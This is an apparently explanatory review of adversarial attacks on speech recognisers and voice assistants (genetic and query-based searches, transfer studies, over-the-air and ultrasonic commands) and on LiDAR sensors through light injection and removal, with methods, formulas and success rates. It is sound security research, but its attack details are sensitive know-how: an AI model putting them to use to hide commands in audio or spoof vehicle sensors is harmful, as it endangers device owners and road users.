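*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) attacked DeepSpeech without using its gradients. It used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, as Carlini and Wagner had, and gave each a target of two words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English.

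The attack begins with a genetic search. The program makes many copies of the recording and computes each copy's CTC loss for the target phrase. It then picks pairs from the best copies and combines each pair into a new copy with about half its samples from each parent. Finally, it adds random noise to some samples and starts the next generation. The noise contains only frequencies above 7 kHz, where hearing is less sensitive.

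The probability p that a sample receives noise changes from one generation to the next:

p_new = α · p_old + β / |current best score − previous best score|

α and β are constants. The second term is β/10 if the best score improved by 10, and 10β if it improved by only 0.1, so the search adds more noise when it is stuck.

Random changes are inefficient near the end, so once the transcript is within two character edits of the target, the program estimates the gradient instead. It changes one audio sample by a small amount and measures how much the loss changes. Doing this for every sample of a five-second recording would take 80,000 queries per step, so Taori and colleagues tested only 100 random samples at each step.

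The attack produced the exact target for 35% of the clips within 3,000 generations, and for 22% within 1,000. The final transcripts were 2.3 character edits from the target on average, so many failures were close. With full access to the model, Carlini and Wagner had succeeded every time. Taori and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the text, but their method needs the character scores to compute the loss. Companies do not have to reveal those scores.

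### Commercial services that return only text

The Devil's Whisper attack needs less information. It uses a commercial service's confidence scores to build a substitute that approximates the service's model, and takes about 1,500 queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) re-ran it on five services with ten commands each. It succeeded in 27 of the 50 cases, ranging from three out of ten on Alibaba's service to eight out of ten on Microsoft's. Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned no confidence scores, so for those three the researchers skipped the step that uses them.

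Their own attack, Occam, needs only the final text. A text-only answer gives a search little to follow, because almost every small change to a harmless recording leaves the transcript unchanged. Occam therefore starts at the other end, with synthetic speech that says the target command. The service already transcribes this as the target, and Occam moves it as close as it can to the harmless recording x without changing the transcript:

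minimise over x':  D(x', x) if f(x') = t, and infinity otherwise

A binary search of 15 queries first finds a point between the two recordings where the transcript is about to change. From there, Occam repeatedly adds random noise and moves slightly towards x, keeping the result only if it is closer to x and the service still returns the target. It also takes larger random steps in directions that have worked before. This adjustment becomes ineffective with tens of thousands of samples, so Occam divides the samples into groups and searches one group at a time.

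Zheng and colleagues tested Occam on services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, with commands such as "open the door" and "navigate to my home". It succeeded in all 50 cases, using 10,000 queries per example on Google and 30,000 on the others. This success rate is not very informative, however, because the search starts from a recording that already works and never accepts one that doesn't. Five other text-only attacks in the same comparison also succeeded every time.

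The loudness of the perturbation is a better measure. Occam's signal-to-noise ratio averaged 14.4 dB, so its perturbation had about 19% of the speech's amplitude. The perturbation was faintest on Alibaba's service, at about 13%, and loudest on Microsoft's, at 29%. The averages for the other five text-only attacks correspond to between 37% and 49%. Occam was a clear improvement on these, but the white-box attacks on Whisper at 40 dB needed only 1%.

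### Fewer queries, but a stranger sound

*ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of queries to a few dozen by no longer hiding the command in a harmless recording. Its attack distorts a spoken command until people can hardly understand it but the service still recognises it. It applies the distortion inside Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser that turns text into vectors, the vectors into a spectrum over time, and the spectrum into sound.

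ALIF adds a perturbation to the vectors. The attacker runs the synthesiser and has its gradients, so they can use gradient descent to make the spectrum as different as possible from that of the clear command. Further steps weaken the low frequencies and add noise. The program sends the sound to the service only when the distortion reaches a new high, and keeps the latest version that the service transcribes correctly. It stops after at most 50 steps. ALIF uses the service only to check that the command survives, whereas Occam uses the service's answers to guide every step of the search.

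Cheng and colleagues tested ten commands and two sentences on services from Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent. With the best of seven settings, the attack succeeded in 46 of 48 cases (95.8%), using about 35 queries per sample. The average success rate across all settings was about 91%. They made ten samples for each target and chose the best one, so finding a working command may take closer to 350 queries. A version that queries the service only once, at the end, succeeded about a third of the time.

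The sound is unlikely to pass as ordinary speech. Twenty volunteers transcribed 32 samples with a word error rate of 80%. The five native English speakers among them had a rate of 55%, so they understood a fair part of the commands. Cheng and colleagues suggest that listeners would blame a bad connection, which is plausible for a stuttering video soundtrack but less so for a loudspeaker in a quiet room.

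Cheng and colleagues put the price of 300,000 queries to Google's speech service at about $1,200, or 0.4 cents each. At that price, queries are cheap for all but the oldest attack. (DeepSpeech is free to run, so the first figure in the table only shows the scale. Zheng and colleagues supplied the estimate of 300,000 queries for that attack.)

| Attack | What the model returns | Queries per example | Cost at 0.4 cents each | Success |
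|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Score for each character | about 300,000 | $1,200 | 35% |
| Devil's Whisper, re-run | Confidence score, if available | about 1,500 | $6 | 54% |
| Occam | Text | up to 30,000 | $120 | 100% |
| ALIF | Text | about 35 | $0.14 | 95.8% |

Queries cost money, and thousands of requests with nearly identical audio could also alert the company, a risk that ALIF largely avoids.

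A company can also disable an attack it doesn't know about by updating its model. Devil's Whisper found that samples which had worked failed on later versions of the services. Cheng and colleagues tested this for ALIF with 50 to 100 working samples per service, made on 1 October 2022. Three months later, all the samples still worked on Amazon's service, as did 94% on Tencent's, 92% on Microsoft's and 74% on iFlytek's. The rates were the same in three further tests over the next two weeks. Distorted commands may well last longer than faint perturbations, because they still contain the command, but these tests covered only ALIF's samples.

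### Playing the sounds to real assistants

A voice assistant is harder to query than a cloud service because someone has to play each sound aloud. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a second attack, NI-Occam, that makes no queries. It alters a song or other recording until the open-source recogniser Kaldi responds to it as it does to a spoken command. NI-Occam adds strong random noise at the start and gradually reduces it, which pushes the search towards sounds that resemble real speech. The resulting recording contains traces of the command, and other recognisers may also respond to these because they too were trained on human speech.

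The researchers played ten such recordings from a loudspeaker about 15 centimetres from each device, in a quiet laboratory, and allowed three attempts. Siri, Cortana and iFlytek's assistant each accepted six commands, and Google Assistant and an Amazon Echo each accepted four, for a total of 26 out of 50 (52%). Simply mixing the spoken command into the music worked in 20% of cases overall, but it worked in five out of ten on Siri, where NI-Occam succeeded with only one more command.

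NI-Occam's advantage is that people rarely understand the command. Among 37 volunteers aged 19 to 24, about 6% recognised more than half of it after one hearing, compared with more than 80% for the simple mixture. But the recordings still sounded abnormal, with volunteers hearing noise in more than half of the cases and talking in almost a third.

Cheng and colleagues also adapted ALIF for loudspeakers. This version uses 400 queries to test 20 perturbations over ten rounds, each with and without added white noise, and keeps only those that the service transcribes correctly both times. They played the samples from 15 centimetres away and sent the recordings to the four cloud services. At the best setting, 81% of the commands worked, counting a command as successful if one of its three recordings was. With ten attempts per command, an Amazon Echo Dot accepted eight of ten commands and Cortana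 accepted seven of twelve.

Distance weakened the attack. In a bedroom, with one of the three loudspeakers tested, the Echo accepted six of seven samples at 15 centimetres, three at 50 centimetres and one at two metres. Cortana accepted seven, six and four at the same distances. In a meeting room with stronger echoes, neither accepted any at two metres. Both teams' experiments show that an attacker can make an assistant carry out commands without access to its model, but the loudspeaker usually has to be very close.

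### Why a chosen phrase rarely transfers

Transfer seldom works for a chosen phrase, although it appeals to attackers because they never have to contact the victim. An optimised example usually gives the target phrase only a slightly higher score than the alternatives on the substitute model. Another model scores the same sounds slightly differently, which can be enough to put an alternative ahead. Even within DeepSpeech, examples that Carlini and Wagner optimised against one decoder often failed to produce the exact phrase with another.

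Longer phrases make this worse. Suppose a target has 20 characters and each has a 90% chance of appearing correctly on the second model, independently of the others. The whole phrase then appears with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. There is an 88% chance of at least one error, which ruins the targeted attack but can help an untargeted one. Real characters are not independent, but small differences between models still make targeted attacks harder to transfer than untargeted ones.

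Some targeted examples do transfer. Chen and colleagues' hijacking examples worked on commercial voice agents closely related to the open models used to make the examples, and NI-Occam relies on traces of a real spoken command. Recent research on transfer between less closely related recognisers has mostly studied untargeted attacks, and the results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether even untargeted attacks work.

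### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to disrupt recognition of live speech, where the attacker has to prepare the perturbation before the words are spoken. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds and uses a language model to predict the words that follow. A generator network then computes a perturbation for the next three seconds. They trained the generator with full access to Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that uses CTC, and kept the perturbation 20 dB below the speech, or at 10% of its amplitude.

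On Wav2Vec 2.0 itself, the word error rate rose from 2% to as much as 35.6%. That figure assumes the perturbation is ready instantly, but the system needs about 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. With a half-second delay, the rate was between 16% and 21%. The same perturbations transferred to some extent to HuBERT, another CTC recogniser, where the rate averaged 11% and reached 19%. Perturbations transferred from HuBERT to Wav2Vec 2.0 gave an average rate of 8%.

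The attacks had almost no effect on Whisper-small. Xie and colleagues tried four: their generator trained on Wav2Vec 2.0, the same generator trained on HuBERT, a version that received the actual words instead of a prediction, and one fixed perturbation for all recordings. Whisper's word error rate was about 4% without an attack and stayed between 4.1% and 5.3% in all 48 combinations of attack and timing. The median error rate was zero even within the three altered seconds.

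Xie and colleagues conclude that Whisper's design is responsible. Whisper computes a spectrum first, whereas the two CTC models take raw samples. Its decoder can also use the surrounding words to correct a damaged one, and its encoder processes up to 30 seconds of audio at once, including the clean speech on both sides of the attack.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, did get examples to transfer between Whisper and CTC models. Their attack does not add a perturbation to the sound. A network called WavLM first converts the recording into a sequence of feature vectors, which describe the speech sounds in each short frame. The attack changes these vectors, and a vocoder, a network that generates sound from such features, turns them back into speech:

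x' = V(E(x) + δ),  with |δ| ≤ 0.1 · |E(x)|

E is the feature network and V is the vocoder. The limit keeps the change to at most a tenth the size of the features. The program uses Whisper-small as the substitute and takes 50 gradient steps to make the correct transcript less likely. It also penalises features that jitter from frame to frame and audio that has too much energy above 6 kHz.

The word error rate on Whisper-small rose from 4.8% to 75.4%. The same recordings produced error rates of 53% on Whisper-large, 40% on HuBERT and 42% on Wav2Vec 2.0. Without the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser, the rate on Whisper-small was only 6.6%, so taking the speech apart and rebuilding it was not the main cause of the increase.

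People could still understand the speech. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered recordings with a word error rate of 5.5%. They judged 86% of the pairs of clean and altered recordings to be indistinguishable, and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of the altered recordings when they heard them without the clean versions for comparison. These results favor an attacker, but the group was small.

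The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Xie and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Wav2Vec 2.0 or HuBERT | Whisper-small |
| Victim with a different design | Whisper-small | HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 |
| Part of the recording changed | Three seconds | All of it |
| Kind of change | Added sound at 20 dB | Altered features, resynthesised |
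| How the attack computes it | In one pass, before hearing the words | In 50 steps, with the full recording |
| Goal | Any error | Any error |
| Word error rate on that victim | 4.1% to 5.3% | 40% and 42% |

The studies tested transfer in opposite directions, so both results can be true. Whisper was trained on far more varied speech than the CTC models, so a change that causes errors in Whisper may be more likely to cause errors in the CTC models than the reverse. The size and kind of the change probably matter too. Liao and colleagues also made ordinary additive attacks on Whisper-small, and these mostly transferred poorly to the CTC models, which fits the pattern Xie and colleagues found.

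Whisper is still vulnerable to some small perturbations. With full access to the model, Olivier and Raj raised the error rate of its largest version to 34% using a perturbation whose amplitude relative to the speech was a tenth of what Xie and colleagues allowed. Xie and colleagues' four attacks all had the same loudness limit, changed only three seconds of audio and came from CTC models, so they do not show that Whisper's design would stop every transferred attack. Neither study ran the obvious test of computing altered features on a CTC model and trying them on Whisper.

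Liao and colleagues also played altered versions of 100 utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for clean speech recorded the same way. They do not name the recogniser, but 78% is much closer to the digital result for Whisper-small, the substitute itself, than to the results for the other models. The test may therefore be better evidence that the attack survives playback than that it transfers to other models.

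### Attacking what different models share

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, used several substitutes at once. Their target is the speech tokenizer, the part of many newer systems that turns sound into the vectors or discrete tokens that a language model processes. The attack, T-SemAttack, adds a perturbation that changes the output of four different encoders as much as possible:

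minimise over δ:  Σ over encoders k of cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ)), plus penalties for audible and large changes

The four encoders fₖ are HuBERT, Whisper's encoder, a tokenizer used in speech synthesis and a standard calculation of spectral features. The attack lowers the cosine between the original and altered vectors for all four together. One of the penalties uses the masking threshold, as Qin and colleagues' attack does. T-SemAttack is untargeted because its loss only moves the vectors away from their original values and doesn't specify a phrase for the model to produce.

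Zhang and colleagues also investigated why such attacks transfer. For 30 recordings, they compared the encoders' gradients and extracted the direction these had most in common. A perturbation along this direction alone gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and only 26% for the attack with the shared direction removed. Random noise with the same energy caused about 10%, and the same perturbation shifted in time about 14%, so the effect depends on matching the perturbation to the speech moment by moment.

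These figures show how the attack works but do not measure transfer, because HuBERT was one of the substitutes. Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on nine speech recognisers and four speech-language models, including commercial systems from iFlytek, OpenAI and Google, and report that it transferred strongly. Some of these models are related to the substitutes. Qwen2-Audio, for example, uses an encoder from the Whisper family, so an attack on Whisper's encoder is more likely to transfer to it.

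### Transfer between point-cloud classifiers

Point clouds are smaller than recordings, so in principle they are easier to attack with queries. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so an attacker who can see a classifier's scores could estimate the full gradient with about 3,000 queries, compared with 80,000 for five seconds of speech. But an outsider usually can't submit point clouds to a car's detector the way anyone can pay to submit recordings to an online speech service. Transferring adversarial examples from another model is therefore more relevant to driving than querying, unless the attacker aims a laser at the sensor instead.

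The attack by Xiang and colleagues is poorly suited to transfer to other models. It searches for the smallest change that makes PointNet output the target class, so the resulting example barely succeeds even on PointNet.

In the earlier example with four points, "lamp" scored u₂ + 0.8, or 3.8, against 4 for "table". An attacker who wants the smallest change would lower the score for "table" to just below 3.8, say to 3.79. A second network with the same features that adds 0.7 instead of 0.8 would score "lamp" at 3.7 and still classify the object as a table. Real networks differ much more than this. A critical point for PointNet may have little effect on the output of DGCNN, which also uses the links between neighbouring points.

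Xiang and colleagues expected their method to work on other networks, but that doesn't imply that a single example will. In Tang, Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests, the method worked on every network, but single examples usually failed to transfer, even though the attacks were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success. A targeted example has to produce one particular class, so it should transfer even less often.

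Attacks designed to transfer generally make a different kind of change. The cage-based attack from 2025 bends the whole object smoothly, which changes the overall shape that every classifier has to use. Liao and colleagues' speech attack rebuilds the entire recording instead of adding a faint perturbation fitted to one model. In both cases, the attacker accepts a larger change to the input so that the attack depends less on the details of the substitute model.

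## Tests through loudspeakers and microphones

Cheng and colleagues played distorted commands to voice assistants. The commands worked best from 15 centimetres and often failed at two metres. Whether an adversarial example works across a room depends on how the loudspeaker, air and microphone change the perturbation, and on how well the attacker can allow for these changes in advance.

### What a room does to a perturbation

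Loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others. Walls and furniture add echoes, so the microphone picks up the direct sound followed by later, mostly weaker copies. The room's impulse response, h, describes these copies. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker produced a single sharp click. Each sample of the received sound y is a weighted sum of the samples played:

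y(n) = Σ h(k) · x(n − k)

The sum runs over all delays k. This operation is called convolution and is written x * h. For example, a room might add one echo, half as strong as the direct sound and one millisecond later. A 1,000 Hz tone repeats every millisecond, so the echo lines up with it and raises its amplitude to 1.5 times the original. A 500 Hz tone repeats every two milliseconds, so the echo arrives half a cycle late and halves its amplitude. The echo has therefore tripled the amplitude of the 1,000 Hz tone relative to the 500 Hz tone. The echo's path is only about 34 centimetres longer than the direct one, so a small movement of the microphone changes which frequencies get stronger and which get weaker.

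Ordinary speech usually remains recognisable after such changes, but the target phrase in Carlini and Wagner's 2018 examples is often lost because the model scores it only slightly above the alternatives. *Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a perturbation added to the words "this is for you" makes DeepSpeech write "power off". After playback, the transcript was "this is fo youd".

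They measured the causes separately. In a chamber that absorbs echoes, with the microphones half a metre from the loudspeaker, every transcript of the 2018 examples still contained wrong characters, so the loudspeaker and microphones alone could spoil the attack. In an office at eight metres, where echoes were much stronger relative to the direct sound, the examples never worked. Losing volume with distance did no harm, because DeepSpeech adjusts for loudness. Background noise mattered little when it was at least 26 dB quieter than the attack, but background voices slightly above that level quickly caused errors.

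### Optimising over many rooms

An attacker who knew the impulse response could include it in the optimisation. Measuring it requires access to the room, though, and it changes when the microphone moves. The usual solution is expectation over transformation, which Carlini and Wagner had used against random noise. Here it averages the loss over many possible rooms:

minimise over δ:  average over rooms h of loss(f((x + δ) * h), t),  with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

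Convolution is a weighted sum, so it is easy to compute gradients through it. If the attacker raises sample m of the input slightly, sample n of the received sound changes by h(n − m) times as much, where h is the room's impulse response. The program picks one or more rooms at each step, and over many steps the perturbation comes to rely on features that survive in most of them. The method comes from research on images, where it produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every angle.

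The same technique can protect people from unwanted transcription. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) uses 615 impulse responses measured in real rooms to optimise perturbations that protect speakers' privacy against commercial recognisers.

Qin and colleagues applied expectation over transformation to Lingvo, using simulated rooms. Their simulator treats each reflection as sound from a mirror image of the loudspeaker behind the wall. They generated 1,000 random rooms for the optimisation and another 100 from the same distribution for testing. They first searched for a perturbation that worked in one random room. They then raised the amplitude limit and counted an example as successful only if it worked in several random rooms at once.

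In the unseen rooms, the 2018 attack and the masked attack had a 0% success rate. The robust version produced the exact target sentence in 62.96% of cases, or 64.64% with a higher amplitude limit. In the same rooms, Lingvo transcribed only 31.37% of the unaltered recordings perfectly, about half the robust version's success rate.

Qin and colleagues then tried to hide the robust perturbations below the masking threshold. This worked for 81% of them, while the rest no longer worked in enough rooms. The success rate fell to 49.65%. If that figure covers only the examples that could be hidden, the rate for all the examples is about 40%, counting the rest as failures.

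Listeners still reported noise in 83% of the masked robust examples, compared with all of the unmasked ones and 6% of the clean recordings. When they heard a masked example next to the original, they picked out the original 89% of the time.

All these rooms were simulated. The tests included echoes but no actual loudspeaker, microphone or background noise. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their robust examples do not fully work when played over the air.

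### Four tests with real playback

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs to attack Kaldi. They added random noise during the optimisation to represent differences between devices, but did not simulate echoes. They tested two long commands, a ten-word request for a credit card payment and a twelve-word instruction to call a phone number. Three loudspeakers played the songs in a meeting room, and a phone 1.5 metres away recorded them for Kaldi.

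The reported success rates ranged from 60% to 96%, depending on the command and the loudspeaker. These are shares of words, not of complete commands, so a rate of 90% on the ten-word command could mean that Kaldi got one word wrong every time.

The perturbations were also loud. Their amplitude was more than 80% of the song's (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.3 to 1.7 dB), compared with 12% to 20% for the versions that Yuan and colleagues fed to Kaldi as files. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the songs made for playback. None could identify a word of the command, and many blamed the loudspeaker or thought the song sounded like a radio.

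In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) used the shorter targets "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google". They hid each phrase in two four-second clips of music and played them to DeepSpeech from half a metre away. Their optimisation averaged over 615 measured impulse responses, added random noise and restricted the perturbation to frequencies that ordinary devices reproduce well.

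For each of the six combinations of phrase and music, the researchers found an example that worked in ten out of ten plays, both through a loudspeaker and over a radio. To find it, they played up to 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours per combination, and reported the quietest version that always worked. Because they chose the examples for their 100% success rate, that rate is weak evidence of how the examples would perform in another room or on other equipment.

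The perturbations' amplitude was between 21% and 98% of the music's. Between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, but nobody made out the phrase. Even when given eight phrases to choose from, at most 8% picked the right one.

Yakura and Sakuma also tested how much each part of their simulation helped, using "hello world" as the target. Without the impulse responses, they could still find examples that worked, but the perturbation had to be louder than the music. Including the impulse responses reduced the amplitude needed by a factor of about five for one clip and six for the other. When they removed either the frequency limit or the added noise, none of the examples worked.

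#### Attacks on rooms the attacker has never visited

In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) tried to attack Kaldi without knowing which room the audio would be played in. They drew room sizes, echo times, and loudspeaker and microphone positions at random, then tested the resulting examples in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics. The loudspeaker was about three metres from the microphone. They made 20 examples for each setting and played each one five times, leaving out a few that were too distorted to play.

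At best, five of the 20 examples produced the exact target, in the test with the shortest echoes, where sound took 0.42 seconds to fade by 60 dB. At 0.65 seconds, only the version that simulated the longest echoes succeeded, with two examples. Limiting the perturbation by the hearing thresholds reduced the best result at 0.42 seconds from five examples to two.

In three other rooms, one or two of the 20 examples worked. When furniture or a wall blocked the direct path, none worked in two of these rooms. One worked in the third, where the loudspeaker stood outside an open door.

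Schönherr and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one working example. That is reasonable if the attacker can play many recordings or test them first. An attacker who has only one chance and can't tell which example will work in the victim's room would usually fail.

They also conclude that examples for random rooms are more likely to succeed than examples adapted to the actual room. The transcripts of the random-room examples did contain fewer errors, but each method produced six exact matches across speech, music and birdsong. The experiment suggests that knowing the room may not help much, but it does not suggest that this knowledge makes the attack worse.

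Metamorph achieved much higher rates against DeepSpeech. It used 370 measured impulse responses, none from the test building. Averaging over them was not enough, because the perturbation still adapted to the particular rooms and devices in the collection. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second network, a discriminator, which tries to recognise the room, distance and device from the sound's features. The attacker's loss became:

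average CTC loss + γ · change in output under noise − β · discriminator's loss

The minus sign rewards perturbations that make the discriminator fail, which removes features specific to one setting. The middle term discourages perturbations whose output changes when the program adds a little noise.

The targets were commands of one to five words, such as "restart" and "turn off the cellular network". Chen and colleagues played each example 100 times at each location and counted only exact transcripts. With averaging alone, about 60% succeeded at two metres and none beyond that. The improved version succeeded every time up to five metres, 90% of the time at six and 50% at eight. The success rate was above 85% at 11 of 20 places without a clear path to the microphone.

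Another version, designed to sound better, alters less of the recording and shapes the perturbation to resemble music or background sounds. It succeeded more than 90% of the time up to three metres, but 50% at five. The attack was less reliable on cheaper phones. On the cheapest of the four tested, this version succeeded about 50% of the time at three metres, and the louder version 65% at five.

Listeners can't make out the "inaudible commands" in the paper's title, but they can hear noise in the altered clips. When 50 volunteers heard each altered clip after the original, they judged at most 12% of the clips as sounding the same as the original. When they heard a difference, it was almost always noise rather than a changed word, and most of them blamed poor recording or playback equipment.

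| Attack | Recogniser | Distance | Best result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | Kaldi | 1.5 m | 96% | Correct words |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 0.5 m | 100% | Plays of examples selected on the same equipment |
| Imperio | Kaldi | about 3 m | 25% | Examples that gave the exact target |
| Metamorph | DeepSpeech | 6 m | 90% | Plays that gave the exact target |

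Metamorph's lead over Imperio may be partly due to easier conditions. The two attacks targeted recognisers that work differently, and Metamorph used a high-quality loudspeaker and short targets, with at most one character for every five frames of sound. Metamorph also took five to seven hours to optimise a six-second example, while Imperio took about 80 minutes for a ten-second one. All four teams had full access to the recogniser they attacked.

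### Newer recognisers and car cabins

Protopopov (*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, 2026) repeated this kind of attack on Wav2Vec 2.0. He averaged the loss over more than 700 simulated rooms, imitated the limited frequency range of loudspeakers and microphones, and added silence of random length at both ends of the recording. The silence is needed because the recogniser splits the sound into short windows, and an attacker can't know where these will start in a new recording.

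Protopopov played one example ten times for each version of the method. The best version produced the exact target four times, with a word error rate of 9%, so the failed transcriptions were close to the target. The method succeeded once without the random silence and never without the simulated rooms.

Adding a masking penalty unexpectedly made the attack more reliable. Without it, all ten plays failed, even with all the simulations in use. Extra optimisation may explain the improvement, because the program increased the penalty only after an example had worked in every simulated room, then kept optimising. The masked example took 11.5 hours to make, compared with one hour for the unmasked one. The masked example still sounded noisy.

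Smartphone recordings by Liao and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks survive playback more easily than targeted ones, although the volume in that test was fixed and the microphone faced the loudspeaker. The alterations in the AudioHijack attack by Chen and colleagues sound like echoes, but a perturbation that sounds like an echo does not necessarily survive a real one.

Cars add engine, wind and tyre noise. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes tests inside a car that was parked with the engine off, idling, or cruising at about 40 to 50 miles per hour. Like Raina and colleagues' muting clip, the attack uses a short sound meant to work with any speech. In a car, this sound is modelled on a horn. The cabin's loudspeakers played the speech, and a separate loudspeaker near the driver's seat played the attack.

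This set-up is closer to driving than a test in an office, but the attacker needs a loudspeaker inside the car. For each recogniser and type of attack, three prefixes played ten times each gave 30 recordings per driving condition. The tests used only one speech recording, so they can show whether a prefix still works in road noise, but not whether it works with different voices and sentences.

Cabin noise averaged 45.5 dB with the engine off and 49.8 dB with it idling. In Metamorph's office tests, the better-sounding version succeeded about 85% of the time with background noise at 45 dB and 60% at 50 dB, while the louder version remained reliable. An idling engine could therefore disrupt a quieter attack played at the same volume, though music differs from engine noise and the distances in a car are shorter.

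Chen and colleagues suggest that altered music from a hacked car loudspeaker could change the navigation route or suddenly turn up the volume. Their experiments used phones in a building, so they provide no evidence that a car would carry out such commands.

### Hidden commands and ultrasound

An attacker who only wants a device to obey a command can play a hidden voice command, which sounds mostly like noise to people, instead of altering existing speech or music. Hidden voice commands are an older form of the distorted commands that Cheng and colleagues made. Early versions worked through loudspeakers, but the white-box version targeted an older recogniser without a neural network, and the black-box version needed a lot of human feedback. Yuan and colleagues also point out that people easily notice the noise.

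Ultrasonic attacks make no audible noise. *DolphinAttack* (2017) shifts a spoken command to frequencies above 20 kHz, which people can't hear. A microphone's response is slightly nonlinear, so its output includes a small component proportional to the square of its input. Squaring a mixture of two ultrasonic tones 1 kHz apart produces several tones, including one at 1 kHz. In the same way, the microphone converts the shifted command back to speech frequencies, and the recogniser transcribes it correctly.

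*DolphinAttack* reports successful ultrasonic attacks on assistants including Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa. The attack exploits a weakness in the microphone, so the attacker needs no gradients, queries or substitute model. For the same reason, a recogniser trained to resist adversarial examples would remain exposed, but a microphone that suppresses ultrasound could stop the attack.

Voice assistants remain vulnerable despite better microphones. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) reports an average success rate of 76% on five assistants, including Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, and a range of 8.85 metres. That range is longer than in any of the four playback attacks, which targeted open-source recognisers instead of real assistants.

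Ultrasound attacks require special equipment near the victim, but an altered song can reach people through ordinary media. Yuan and colleagues put a song altered to contain the command "open the door" in a YouTube video and also broadcast it over a simulated radio station. A phone app from iFlytek transcribed the command in both cases, although they had not used iFlytek's model to make the song. In the video test, the phone was up to half a metre from the loudspeaker. Another command, "airplane mode on", never worked on the same app. The app only turned speech into text, so the tests did not involve carrying out the commands.

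## Tests on LiDAR sensors

An attacker who edits a file can place every point of a cloud to the centimetre. Xiang and colleagues' attack would move a typical point on a car by about 2 centimetres. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the VLP-16, the rotating Velodyne LiDAR used in most of the physical experiments, measures distance only to within about 2 centimetres. The sensor's ordinary error is therefore as large as the perturbation, and each new scan hits slightly different spots on the object. An attacker outside the car has much less control. They can make returns appear or vanish in roughly the place they want, for as long as their equipment reaches the sensor.

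Small shifts that the attacker can't control have very little effect on object detection. Jin and colleagues used radio interference to displace the VLP-16's points by up to 10 centimetres, then added random errors of that size to recorded driving scenes. Five detectors kept more than 92% of their average precision. Calculated shifts would do more damage, but they require control over each point. Researchers who work with real sensors have therefore mostly abandoned unnoticeable changes and try to create whole fake objects or hide real ones.

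### How light adds and erases points

A LiDAR cannot easily distinguish its own returning light from light from another source. If it receives a pulse from an attacker's laser, it records a point in the direction it is scanning, at the distance that matches the delay since it sent its own pulse. The attacker can move a point nearer or farther along the beam, but not sideways. Each nanosecond of timing error moves the point by 15 centimetres.

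The oldest method, from 2015, is a relay, which detects the sensor's pulse and sends one back. Because the pulse must first reach the attacker, the false point can't appear closer to the sensor than the attacker's equipment. Synchronised injection removes this limit by detecting where the sensor is in its scan, predicting the next pulses and firing early enough to put a point right in front of the car. This works only if the sensor fires in a predictable rhythm.

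Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured the precision of the spoofing method on a VLP-16. Individual points missed their intended distance by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. This is precise enough to draw the outline of a car or a person, but far too coarse to reproduce a 2-centimetre perturbation.

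An attacker can erase points in several ways. A strong continuous beam blinds the receiver, but in the 2017 demonstration it hid only a metal plate of about 40 by 40 centimetres, for less than four seconds. A later attack moves an object's points to within the sensor's minimum range, where many sensors discard them automatically. This attack needs the same synchronisation as injecting points.

Sato and colleagues introduced a third method, high-frequency removal, which needs no synchronisation. The attacker fires pulses faster than the sensor does, so at least one false pulse falls into every measurement. The sensor records the false pulse instead of the real echo, and the object's points scatter to random distances. The attack replaces the points instead of deleting them, but a detector no longer finds anything shaped like a car. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming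 Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) ranks the attack among the most effective on LiDAR.

### From a few dozen points to thousands

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, first repeated an earlier injection attack on a VLP-16 sensor. Blindly injected points did not fool the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, so the researchers calculated which points to add, much as the digital attacks do, and accounted for the processing that follows detection. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes the result as a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the car, and *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives a success rate of 75%.

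The calculation made up for a shortage of points. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees of the sensor's view. According to Sato and colleagues, Cao and colleagues' equipment could fake 60 points, and the equipment used in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) could fake 200, across less than 8 degrees. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) puts the second figure at 140. With so few points, the attacker had to find a weakness in the detector, such as a sparse pattern that it would still accept as a vehicle.

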